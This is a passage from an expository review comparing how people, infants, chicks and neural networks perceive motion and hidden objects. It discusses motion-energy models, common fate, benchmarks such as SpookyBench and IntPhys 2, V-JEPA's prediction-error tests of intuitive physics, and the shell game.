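The model then squares the responses, so that dark dots on white count as much as white dots on black. It pools them over neighbouring positions and divides by the total activity nearby, which reduces the effect of contrast. The result, called motion energy, depends little on what is moving, since feathers and white dots moving at the same speed leave the same slant.

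One remaining difficulty is that a straight edge seen through a small window only shows its movement at right angles to itself. Suppose a diamond moves right at 2 pixels per frame. Its upper right edge seems to move diagonally upwards at 1.4 pixels per frame, which fits any velocity whose rightward and upward parts add up to 2. For the lower right edge, the rightward part minus the upward part must equal 2. Only a velocity of 2 to the right and 0 upwards satisfies both conditions. The model's next stage finds this "intersection of constraints" by adding up the filter responses compatible with the same velocity.

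Eero Simoncelli and David Heeger published a model of this kind in 1998 to explain the behaviour of neurons in MT, a motion area of the primate brain. Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024) compared it with 40 learned optical-flow models in *Object segmentation from common fate*. Common fate is the Gestalt principle that people see things that move together as belonging together. For each motion model, the researchers trained a small network to outline the moving object in 901 realistic computer-generated videos. They then replaced the pictures with 500 random dots that moved in the same way, and showed each dot for eight frames, so that the object could not be identified from any single frame.

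Each outline's score was the area it shared with the true outline, divided by the total area the two covered. On dots, the 1998 model scored 0.60 and the best learned model 0.38. FlowFormer++, the best on ordinary video at 0.91, scored 0.09 on dots. The 1998 model scored 0.76 on ordinary video, and 22 of the 40 learned models beat it there. Recent flow models were mostly better than older ones on ordinary video and worse on dots. The choice of training set made no clear difference, but the standard sets contain rendered objects, animated film and driving scenes, all rather unlike random dots.

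In a related task, twelve people watched one second of dots and then chose which of two shapes they had seen. The 1998 model did as well as the best of them, while all the learned flow models did worse than people. People sometimes press the wrong key, so a model that recognises the shapes no better than they do can still score slightly higher. The 1998 model's advantage over the flow models may come partly from its filters, which cover several frames, while the flow models compare only two.

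### Why training did not find the filters

The 1998 model can be written as a convolutional network, so Tangemann and colleagues could test whether training would produce the same weights or better ones. They started from either the original weights or random ones, and trained the filters together with the outlining network on ordinary video.

| Filters in the motion-energy network | Score on ordinary video | Score on random dots |
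|---|---|---|
| All left at their 1998 values | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| Second stage adjusted by training | 0.776 | 0.563 |
| Both stages adjusted by training | 0.804 | 0.468 |
| Both stages learned from random weights, original pooling kept | 0.660 | 0.052 |
| Everything learned from random weights | 0.593 | 0.027 |

The first three rows resemble the zebra and leopard example. In ordinary video, things that move together usually also look alike, so a filter that takes some account of appearance does slightly better. Training therefore led the filters to use appearance, and nothing in the data indicated that this would make them fail on dots.

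The bottom row needs a different explanation. The network that learned everything from scratch also did worse than the 1998 weights on ordinary video, so the training data favoured the old weights over the ones that training found. The architecture could hold this better solution, but gradient descent on 901 videos did not find it. More video or a different training method might have worked.

Those weights are a prior for the network, but they may not be an evolved prior in the animal. Simoncelli and Heeger fitted their model to recordings from neurons that the animal's own visual experience may have helped tune, and Tangemann and colleagues leave open how much of the human ability is innate.

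### Real actions without appearance

Recognising what a person is doing is harder than outlining a rigid object. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, tested this with five exercises: push-ups, pull-ups, lunges, jumping jacks and swings. They showed 22 people four labelled clips of each exercise, then tested them on ordinary clips and on two versions without appearance.

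In one version, random noise fills the frame and moves as the original picture did. If the camera was still, the background noise stays still too, so the body stands out as the only patch of noise that moves. The other version removes this cue by using 500 scattered dots, each lasting at most eight frames before a new one appears elsewhere, so the whole background flickers.

The researchers' own network has one stream for pixels and one for optical flow. To deal with the flicker, they added a "coherence gate" to the flow stream. At each point, the gate takes the direction of movement at the 81 pixels of a 9-by-9 square, draws each direction as an arrow n of length 1, and finds the length of the average arrow:

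c = |(n_1 + n_2 + … + n_81) / 81|

The value of c is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and typically about 0.1 if they point in independent random directions. The gate blocks movement where c is below 0.3 and lets more through as c rises, so that 0.65 counts half as much as 1. It also blocks very small movements and smooths the gating over time. This is a simple form of common fate, which treats neighbouring points that move together as part of an object and the rest as noise.

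Guessing would give 20 per cent in each column of the table.

| | Ordinary video | Moving noise | Flickering dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 84% | 79% |
| Pixels and flow, with the gate | 95% | 68% | 64% |
| Pixels and flow, without the gate | 96% | 61% | 33% |
| Flow with the gate, no pixels | 77% | 68% | 61% |
| Pixels only | 96% | 25% | 20% |
| Pixels and motion energy | 95% | 67% | 24% |
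| E2S-X3D, an earlier network with pixels and flow | 100% | 52% | 42% |
| MViTv2, a standard video network | 100% | 27% | 21% |

MViTv2 made no mistakes on ordinary video but scored close to chance on the dots, and most of the other standard networks did about the same. Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, found a similar split between networks and monkeys. They trained simple read-outs on activity recorded from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, as the animals watched short natural videos. These read-outs still worked when the videos kept the motion but lost shape and texture, whereas read-outs from artificial networks failed, including those from networks trained on video.

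Replacing the gated flow with motion energy made almost no difference on moving noise, but on flickering dots accuracy fell to 24 per cent. This is probably because motion-energy filters respond to any change over time, so a dot that appears or vanishes activates filters for many directions at once. Flicker can't be the whole explanation, since motion energy did well when Tangemann and colleagues also used 500 dots that lasted eight frames. But their network had to outline one object against a background that also moved in training, while Kumar and Giese's had to interpret limb movements after training on videos where the background was often still.

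A built-in bias helps only where its assumptions hold, and the gate has assumptions too. A background that drifts steadily in one direction is coherent, so it would pass through the gate. Kumar and Giese did not tune the gate's settings on the test films, but they designed it to suppress flickering dots, so its 64 per cent on flickering dots is weaker evidence of a general ability than it appears.

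The comparison with people is also slightly uneven. People had already seen the ordinary versions of the test clips, without being told the answers, and may have remembered some of them. They also classified only 75 selected clips, while the networks classified all 174. Neither difference is likely to explain why most video networks scored close to chance.

### Common fate as a theory of what is out there

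Li, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *GenMatter*, built common fate into a model in another way. Their program assumes that a scene consists of small blobs of matter, called particles, and that particles belong to clusters that move more or less rigidly. It then works backwards from the movements in the video to the most probable particles and clusters. A cluster that shifts by t and rotates by R should give a particle at position p the velocity

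v = t + (R − I)(p − c)

where c is the centre of the cluster and I stands for no rotation. If a cluster turns by a tenth of a radian, a particle ten pixels from the centre should move about one pixel sideways. The program lets particles depart somewhat from this prediction, so that it can also follow things that bend.

The researchers showed 150 people displays of random dots, two of them coloured, and asked whether the coloured dots were on the same object. Across 27 displays, the program's accuracy explained 86 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy (r² = 0.86). FlowSAM, a learned model that finds objects from optical flow, explained 4 per cent. With particles but no clusters, the program reached an r² of at most 0.41. When an object slid slowly across its background, 84 per cent of people wrongly put the two dots on the same object, and the program made the same mistake in 88 per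 cent of its runs. It shares some of people's mistakes, which models with high scores on ordinary video generally don't.

GenMatter's lead was smaller on camouflaged objects, which had the same texture as their background. Its overlap score was 0.72, against 0.67 for FlowSAM. It also estimated movement differently for each task, fitting simple geometric transformations to the dots and using optical flow from RAFT, a learned model, for the camouflaged objects. RAFT was among the models that did badly on dots in Tangemann's test. GenMatter's grouping method is general, but someone still has to supply a suitable measure of movement. The method also only identifies objects, and does not represent bodies or what they do.

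Davison, Hao and Sevilla-Lara (2026), in *It's a Matter of Time*, used a program to track many points through a video and gave a network only their paths. The network learned to recognise actions, and even bird species, often better than a matched network given pixels. It recognised owls and woodpeckers well from their movements, while the pixel network hardly recognised them. Movement contains plenty of information, and an ordinary network can learn from it once another program has extracted it.

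### Vision-language models

Vision-language models (VLMs), the systems most people now use, take images or video together with text and answer in text. They train on far more material than the networks above. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) reports that one version of Google's Gemini mistook a single frame of an upright point-light figure for a constellation, while others identified a body. All the models tested failed when the frame was tilted by 20 degrees. That tilt is far from turning the figure upside down, so the models that identified a body may only have recognised a familiar kind of picture from their training data.

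*Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, ActPLD, with 158 films of one person and 70 of two people interacting. Each film has three possible answers. Two human raters got 93 per cent right on the single figures. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 29 and 41 per cent when they had to name the action. Guessing on 158 films would give a score between about 26 and 41 per cent 95 times out of 100, so these results are hard to distinguish from guessing. A few scores were higher, up to 46 per cent, when the models had to name the person's intention.

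ActPLD is less convincing as a test of whether the models could see the movement. The models received eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second, which may be too short to distinguish mopping a floor from sweeping it. For Gemini, the researchers combined the eight frames into a single picture, four across and two down, so it had to infer the movement from a still image. The two raters had much more information if they watched the whole films, as people in such experiments normally do. Two raters are also very few, though this matters less because their scores were so high.

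*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) presents SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos that hide words, objects and moving scenes in visual noise. In most of them, the noise inside the hidden shape moves in the opposite direction to the noise outside it. Each frame on its own looks like static. Six people identified 98 per cent of the contents, while more than 25 vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, identified none.

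A score of zero from every model could mean that none of them can use motion in this way, or that too few frames reached them to show the motion. People also scored zero when the researchers cut the films to one frame a second, but scored 13 per cent at 5 frames a second, 59 per cent at 10 and 95 per cent at 20. According to Kadambi and colleagues, current models typically sample 4 to 16 frames from a video. The SpookyBench films last seven seconds on average, so 16 frames would be little more than two a second, and people would recognise almost nothing at that rate. Upadhyay and colleagues tried four models at rates up to 30 frames a second and still got zero. This is evidence that sampling isn't the whole explanation, unless the models' own software discarded frames again.

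Shrinking the frames causes a similar problem because it blends neighbouring speckles of noise, which are one to three pixels wide in a frame of 960 by 540. In a related experiment, the researchers trained two vision networks only to detect whether a clip contained a hidden shape. Those clips were 256 by 256 pixels, according to the supplement to *Time Blindness* (2026). If the researchers shrank the frames to that size, each new pixel combined about eight old ones, and the finest noise lost most of its contrast.

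Neither network did much better than chance, even on its own training clips. DINOv3 was bound to fail because it processes each frame separately, the researchers averaged the results, and no single frame contains the shape. V-JEPA 2 processes several frames together, so its failure is more informative. It is also rather odd, because networks of that size can usually memorise a hundred clips even when there is nothing to learn from them. A weak signal or unsuitable training settings are as likely to cause such a failure as an inability to detect motion.

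Upadhyay and colleagues also computed optical flow from the videos and drew edges onto the frames where the direction of movement changed. GPT-4o's score then rose from 0 to 59 per cent and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose to 52 per cent, although both stayed below 4 per cent on moving scenes. The models could evidently recognise the shapes once the edges were drawn. The researchers conclude that the models lack a mechanism for extracting motion. However, the drawn edges would help just as much if the models had such a mechanism but their software had discarded frames or blurred the speckles.

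### What the newer models can do

The newest models tested in *SpookyBench* date from 2025, so models from late 2026 may no longer score zero. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these later models on 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people find easy. GPT-6 Astra did best, answering 65.6 per cent of them correctly at least once in three attempts. The benchmark excludes questions that models already answered reliably, so the score is a poor guide to performance on everyday images. The questions also use still pictures, so the models' errors are evidence of remaining weaknesses in perception but not of blindness to motion.

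Several tests from 2026 examine how models handle time in ordinary video. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91 per cent of spatial oddities, such as an object inserted into the scene, but only 31 per cent of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, improved from 19 to 56 per cent on spatial oddities when scaled from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but its temporal score stayed at about 3 per cent. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), models consistently detected a frame of pure noise but were generally close to chance at detecting that two neighbouring frames had been swapped.

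Suitable training can change this. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered 58 per cent of paired questions correctly from the full video, but only 13 per cent, the level expected from guessing, when the same frames were in random order. The model clearly used the order of events, so VLMs can use information about time. However, its videos showed recognisable things in every frame. Noticing that a visible cup has moved left is a different task from finding a cup that is visible only through a difference in movement.

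### Frames, data or mechanism?

Too few frames could explain much of the failure of VLMs, but less of the failure of the action-recognition networks. When Han and colleagues cut their six-dot films to three frames, both people and the Motion Perceiver still recognised ten actions with more than 40 per cent accuracy, so a few frames are enough for a system that measures movement well. Sampling does complicate Kumar and Giese's result. Their pixel stream took every fifth frame, so a dot that lasted eight frames appeared in at most two of the sampled frames. Their flow stream used flow computed between neighbouring frames, so it had finer timing information.

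A lack of dots in the training data can't be the full explanation either, because the Motion Perceiver and the gated network never trained on dots. They learned how bodies move from ordinary video, and could apply this to dots because little except movement reached the relevant layers. The standard networks could have learned the same thing from the same clips, but learning it was unnecessary because appearance was nearly always enough to give the right answer.

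It is less clear whether training directly on dots or noise would close the gap. Upadhyay and colleagues trained two VLMs on 100, 400 or 1,100 SpookyBench videos, and both scored zero on new ones every time. Kumar and Giese cite 2022 work by Filip Ilic and colleagues in which video networks had difficulty with appearance-free films even after training on them. But 1,100 videos is few for a model that has to learn a new way of finding shapes, and more videos would not have helped if its software had already blurred the speckles.

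The remaining explanation is a missing mechanism, either because the architecture can't compute the motion or because training doesn't lead it to do so. For the motion-energy network, the problem was training, since the same layers worked with the 1998 weights and failed with learned ones. For VLMs, nobody has shown which it is. Supplying motion from outside seems to be an efficient remedy in ordinary video too. *MotionEnhancer* (2026) added motion features from a video-generating model to a VLM. On a test of fine movements, the VLM with these features and 25,000 training examples beat a version trained on far more data.

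A better experiment could use SpookyBench's own program, which can generate any number of new videos. Researchers could make the speckles large enough to survive any resizing, give the model every frame, train it on a hundred thousand clips, and test it on words it had never seen in noise. If the model succeeded, the problem was a lack of training data. If it failed while a small network with motion-energy filters succeeded on the same clips, the case that the model lacks a necessary mechanism would be much stronger than it is now.

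## Can models learn from video what infants know about objects?

Adults see dots that move together as parts of one object. Infants a few months old do something similar with partly hidden things, and they also seem to expect an object to go on existing when it passes out of sight. Psychologists study such expectations mainly with the violation-of-expectation method. They show an infant two events that look as similar as possible, except that one breaks a rule about objects and the other obeys it. If infants look longer at the impossible event, researchers infer that the infants expected something else. Most of these experiments begin with habituation, in which infants watch a similar event repeatedly until they lose interest in the features that both test events share.

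### The rod and the drawbridge

In 1983, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod that moved from side to side behind a block, which hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two short rods, even though these matched the parts they had already seen. Apparently they had taken the moving ends for a single rod, so the gap was new to them. Infants who had seen a stationary rod behind the block showed no such preference, although adults see one rod in both cases. Four-month-olds therefore seem to have relied on the ends moving together, a cue called common fate.

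Two years later, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman habituated five-month-olds to a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, and then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, because the experimenters had secretly moved the box out of the way. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they were already used to the full swing. When the box stood beside the screen, out of its path, they did not look longer at the full swing.

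Baillargeon and her colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box still exists and that a solid screen cannot pass through it. In 1987, Baillargeon reported the same result for infants of four and a half months, and for three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly. Jean Piaget had thought that infants develop this knowledge later, partly because those younger than about eight months don't search for a toy once a cloth covers it.

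### Inborn, learned or merely familiar?

Spelke attributes such results to core knowledge. On her account, infants expect objects to move as connected wholes, follow continuous paths, and not pass through one another. She holds that experience adds detail to these principles but does not create them.

Critics of the drawbridge experiment have a simpler explanation for why infants looked longer at the impossible full swing. It was also familiar and contained more movement, and infants who have not fully habituated often prefer what they already know. In 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues tested infants without habituating them first and found that they looked longer at the full swing whether or not it was possible. In three further studies in 2000, researchers varied what infants saw beforehand and attributed their looking times to familiarity and novelty. Baillargeon replied that the critics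 had changed the procedure in important ways. Familiarity alone also does not easily explain the original control experiment, in which infants saw the same two swings and did not prefer the full one.

The drawbridge experiment is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. In 2004, Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner tested four-month-olds without habituating them first. The infants still looked longer when a wide object disappeared behind or inside something too narrow to hide it.

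Other laboratories have repeated the rod experiment with four-month-olds, but younger infants respond differently. Alan Slater and colleagues reported in 1990 that newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had earlier seen only two pieces. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found in 1995 that two-month-olds could see the ends as connected if the block hid less of the rod. This improvement with age could come from learning or from maturing eyesight. In 2006, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found that even newborns saw the ends as connected when the rod jumped between positions instead of gliding, so newborns may have trouble seeing the motion rather than interpreting it.

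By four months, an infant has been awake for about a thousand hours and has had plenty of time to learn. As with biological motion, chicks provide better evidence for an inborn ability. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported in 2011 that chicks that had never seen one object hide another searched for a vanished object behind the screen large enough to conceal it. Whether human infants are born with this ability is still an open question. Luo and colleagues argue that core knowledge appears too early to depend on language, but they do not settle whether it is inborn or learned early.

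### How V-JEPA predicts what it cannot see

If a network with no built-in knowledge of objects learned these expectations from ordinary video, that would at least show that they can be learned from what a child can see. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested this with V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

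V-JEPA learns by filling in gaps. It takes a clip of 16 frames lasting three seconds and divides it into 1,568 small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. The training program hides large areas of the picture for the whole clip. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into features, which are lists of numbers that describe their content. A second network, the predictor, estimates the features of the hidden blocks. Training reduces the error

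S = ‖p(f(x)) − g(y)‖₁

where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the hidden part, f is the encoder, p is the predictor, and the bars add up the absolute differences. The target features come from g, a copy of the encoder that sees the whole clip. Its weights follow those of f slowly, as a running average. If both encoders could change freely, they could produce the same features for every video and reach an error of zero without learning anything.

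A network that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf on a tree, even if the leaf's fluttering is unpredictable. V-JEPA can leave such details out of its features, because leaving them out makes prediction easier. Its training includes no definition of an object and no object labels.

The same formula gives a measure of surprise, which here means only the size of the prediction error. In a test, x is the first few frames of a video and y is the frames that follow. The program repeats the calculation along the video and averages the errors. When a possible video is compared with a matched impossible one, the video with the larger average error is taken to be the impossible one, so guessing would be right half the time. A large error may have causes other than an impossible event.

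### Which principles V-JEPA learned

The largest V-JEPA model chose correctly for 98 per cent of pairs in IntPhys, a test with simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, a simulated test covering more principles, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses films of real objects. To get results for each principle, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller version five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. The table lists the principles on which training clearly helped.

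| Principle | Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 71% | 54% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72% | 53% |
| Continuous paths | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Continuous paths | GRASP | 65% | 55% |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Support | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62% | 54% |

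Training did not clearly help with constant colour, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or with gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. Limited memory readily explains the InfLevel-lab failures, because those tests depend on something shown earlier, such as a cup without a bottom, and V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time. Memory is a less obvious explanation for the failures on solidity and collisions in GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low to capture exact contacts, or that contacts between objects were too rare in the training videos.

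They also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language-based models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did little better than untrained networks. The comparison is only approximate, because VideoMAEv2 had trained on different videos, and the language-based models had to answer a written question about which video was impossible. Gemini gave no choice in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, which counted as errors. The researchers also picked the number of frames that gave each model its best score on each principle. When they used the same number of frames throughout, V-JEPA's scores fell only slightly.

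### How little video was enough

V-JEPA needed little variety in its training data. Garrido and colleagues cut HowTo100M, a collection containing 15 years of instructional video, to 128 hours, and the network still chose correctly for more than 70 per cent of the IntPhys pairs testing each principle. A network with only 115 million parameters, trained on the full collection, scored above 85 per cent.

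A four-month-old has seen far more than 128 hours, so lack of time is a poor argument that infants could not have learned what they know about objects. But the network went through its 128 hours about 2,000 times, because total training was fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video. An infant sees each moment once, although it may remember some of them.

The kind of video mattered more than the amount. V-JEPA scored close to chance after training on Something-Something, a set of about 200,000 short clips of people handling objects. It did better after training on the cooking and repair videos in HowTo100M. The researchers don't explain this difference, which is surprising because clips of people handling objects seem ideal for learning how objects behave. The choice of what to hide in the training videos mattered much less. Hiding random blocks instead of large areas lowered the IntPhys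 score by only about five points.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network does not need built-in core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. Their results support this for object permanence, continuous paths and constant shape in simple scenes. They don't show how infants acquire the same expectations, since evolution could have built in expectations that a child could also have learned.

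### A harder test with the same principles

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test after V-JEPA had nearly solved the old one. It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, with realistic lighting and often a moving camera. In every scene an object or event passes out of view. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only when the path is clear.

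Like the box beside the drawbridge, this design controls for differences between the movements themselves. If one movement is simply harder for a model to predict, the model will get one pair right and the other wrong, for a score of 50 per cent. Bordes and colleagues compared several kinds of model on both versions of the test.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
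| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |
| People | not tested in this study | 96% |

These 2025 scores slightly overstate the models' performance, because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. The human score comes from a majority vote among three viewers.

The table also weakens the case for predicting features rather than pixels. On the old test, Cosmos-4B did almost as well as V-JEPA 2, which predicts features. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos-4B as a pixel predictor because it predicts a compressed version of the picture designed for generating video.

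Bordes and colleagues suggest that the drop is due to memory, since objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests. Complicated scenery cannot be the main reason, because V-JEPA 2 scored 54 per cent on the easiest scenes, which contain plain coloured shapes, and 59 per cent on the most realistic ones. Camera movement doesn't explain it either, because the models were also close to chance with a fixed camera. If memory is the reason, V-JEPA may expect hidden objects to persist but lose track of them after a few seconds, and an infant who forgot the box that quickly would also fail the drawbridge test.

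### What does a pass show?

The original IntPhys also used sets of four, so V-JEPA could not have scored 98 per cent on it just because some movements are harder to predict than others. Its predictions had to depend on what the earlier frames contained. But in ordinary video, things present at one moment are nearly always present a second later. Learning this regularity may be enough for a short test, and it is a fair approximation to object permanence. We can tell whether a model has learned a statistical regularity or an expectation about objects only when the circumstances change.

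Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, generated controlled videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the ball either stopped at the level of the platform or fell past it. Stopping is physically possible on the platform but not over the opening. V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was larger when the ball stopped in both cases, so the error depended on how the ball moved and not on whether the movement was possible.

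In the same study, Hristov and colleagues tried to use the error to detect impossible events. They set a threshold on separate videos and applied it to new ones. It wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the physically possible videos, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform. In another test, repeating a single frame produced a larger error than the original video did, although a frozen picture breaks no law of physics.

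This makes V-JEPA's 98 per cent on support harder to interpret. If the impossible event in a test is always an object failing to fall, a network that predicts stopping poorly will score highly without taking support into account. The two studies used different versions of V-JEPA, so the earlier version may not share this weakness, but only a test that varies movement and support independently can rule it out.

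V-JEPA 2 learned features that contain a little information about whether a video is physically possible. When Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these features to separate possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2, it was right 58 per cent of the time on new scenes. The same kind of classifier was right 49 per cent of the time with VideoMAEv2's features and 50 per cent with simple statistics of the pixels.

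A model can also choose correctly because of errors in parts of the picture unrelated to the impossible event. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) compared the error at the time and place of the impossible event with the average error over the whole video. One network, trained on video from children's head cameras, chose correctly for about 80 per cent of pairs testing continuous paths when they used the whole-video average, but for only 54 per cent when they used the error at the event itself. Much of its apparent success therefore came from other parts of the picture. For a V-JEPA model trained on two million ordinary videos, accuracy instead rose from 68 to 73 per cent, which is consistent with the impossible event causing the error.

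### Vision-language models and hidden objects

Researchers can test vision-language models more directly because these models can answer questions about objects. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024), by Yijiang Li and colleagues, introduced CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, ranging from those that Piaget placed in infancy, such as object permanence, to abstract reasoning. According to Luo and colleagues, larger models did no better than smaller ones on some of the simplest abilities. GPT-4o came close to people at understanding intentions, which children master at about six or seven, but failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can do at about three. These models are now old, but the results show that a model can acquire abilities in a different order from a child.

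*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 388 questions about still pictures, such as finding a matching shape or following a line through a tangle. Gemini 3 Pro got 49.7 per cent right, GPT-5.2 got 34.4, and 16 adults averaged 94.1. The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds.

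Despite the benchmark's name, many of its tasks, such as mazes and paper folding, are far beyond a baby. One task that does involve hidden objects is counting the blocks in a stack, including those the viewer can't see. Adults got every count right, while no model got more than 21 per cent right. All the children tested came from one school. The models date from late 2025, so the exact gap is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

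Models sometimes fail questions about a video even when they can identify the relevant details. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, tested models on 8,000 questions about real videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57 per cent correctly, against an average of 91 per cent for 11 people. The researchers then paired 200 of the questions with easier ones about a detail a viewer had to notice to answer the original. Six of seven models answered 70 to 86 per cent of the easier questions correctly, at least 32 percentage points more than on the original questions.

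The shell game better isolates the ability to keep track of a hidden object. Someone hides a ball under one of several cups, swaps the cups, and asks where the ball is. Liu and Lee first examined real videos of the game from an older benchmark in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 per cent on that benchmark, but in many of the videos the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a model could find the ball without following the swaps. On the videos with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, Gemini's score fell to 31 per cent, slightly below the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

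Liu and Lee then generated 100 videos with three identical cups or cards and five swaps. All the standard models, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored close to chance. Most were nearly perfect on videos without swaps, but this is little evidence of object permanence, because the opening frames show where the ball is. Gemini 3 sometimes got even these wrong by describing swaps that had not happened.

Part of the difficulty may be the models' design, which is usually a transformer. Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects through an arbitrarily long video belongs to a class of problems that a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot solve unless it writes out intermediate steps. But this result does not explain why models also performed at chance with two cups, where they only had to determine whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

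Writing down the steps did help. Molmo2, an open model, could already track objects in video when asked, but it guessed at the shell game like the others. Liu and Lee trained it to write out the cup's path before answering, and its score rose above 90 per cent. This training used only text, so it probably didn't improve the model's vision but got it to use the tracking ability it already had. The model still had to put the cup's path into words, which people don't need to do.

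### Teaching permanence and solidity directly

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, tried to supply the missing expectations as training data. They wrote 150 programs, each generating many variants of one animated scene, such as three balls rolling through parallel tunnels or a ball rolling towards a barrier with a hole in it. They trained a video generator, PWM-WROP, on 10,000 clips from each program. It received the first half of each clip and had to produce the second half, which contained the important event. Twenty people then compared its videos with those of 13 other generators, without knowing which model had made each one.

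PWM-WROP came third, 44 rating points behind two commercial models that tied for first. With that gap, each of them would be expected to win about 56 per cent of comparisons against it, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The test scenes came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the result does not show whether the model can handle a new kind of scene. The researchers also did not include the model as it was before this training, so it is unclear how much it improved.

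It ranked first of the 14 models when a moving screen hid objects and then revealed them, but only eighth when objects collided. Each ranking is based on only about 5 to 14 comparisons per model. Still, V-JEPA had the same difficulty with collisions, and PWM-WROP had trained on many thousands of them, so the rarity of collisions in ordinary video can't fully explain the difficulty. Both of the top-ranked commercial models also let a ball roll through a hole half its width.

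The evidence that models can learn a principle from video alone is therefore strongest for object permanence, continuous paths and constant shape, at least in simple scenes where objects are out of sight for only a few seconds. Whether models learn gravity and support is doubtful until they pass tests like the one with the platform and the opening. Both models that predict features and models that generate video still make mistakes about solidity and collisions.

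One possible reason is that solidity makes a difference only when objects touch. As with the zebra's shape and stripes, two rules fit most of the data. A network that predicts each object's movement separately will be right about almost every frame of ordinary video, and so will a network that has learned that objects cannot pass through each other. The few frames that distinguish the two rules also add little to a training error averaged over the whole picture, although they matter most to an animal about to walk into a tree.

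## What do animals and networks learn from the same limited experience?

Infants and networks differ both in what they have seen and in how they learn, so when a network fails a test that infants pass, either difference could be the reason. Researchers can separate the two by giving an animal and a network the same experience and then the same test. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, argue that nobody can tell whether machines learn like animals without matching both the experience and the test. In terms of Bayes' rule, the two learners then have the same data, so any difference in how they generalise must come from their biases or their way of learning. If they generalise alike, the network's biases are enough for that task, although the animal may rely on different ones.

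Unlike most newborn animals, chicks can grow up in surroundings that an experimenter fully controls, because they walk on their first day and don't need a parent to feed them.

### One object for a week

In 2013, the psychologist Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where two of the walls were computer screens. Each chick hatched and was moved to its chamber in darkness. For the next week it saw a single virtual object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Wood used two objects and showed each from either the front or the side.

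In the second week, one screen showed the chick's own object and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The chick's own object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, while the other object always appeared from the familiar viewpoint. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen in the first week. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. Chicks were correct on 79 per cent of trials with the old viewpoint and 69 per cent with new ones; chance was 50 per cent.

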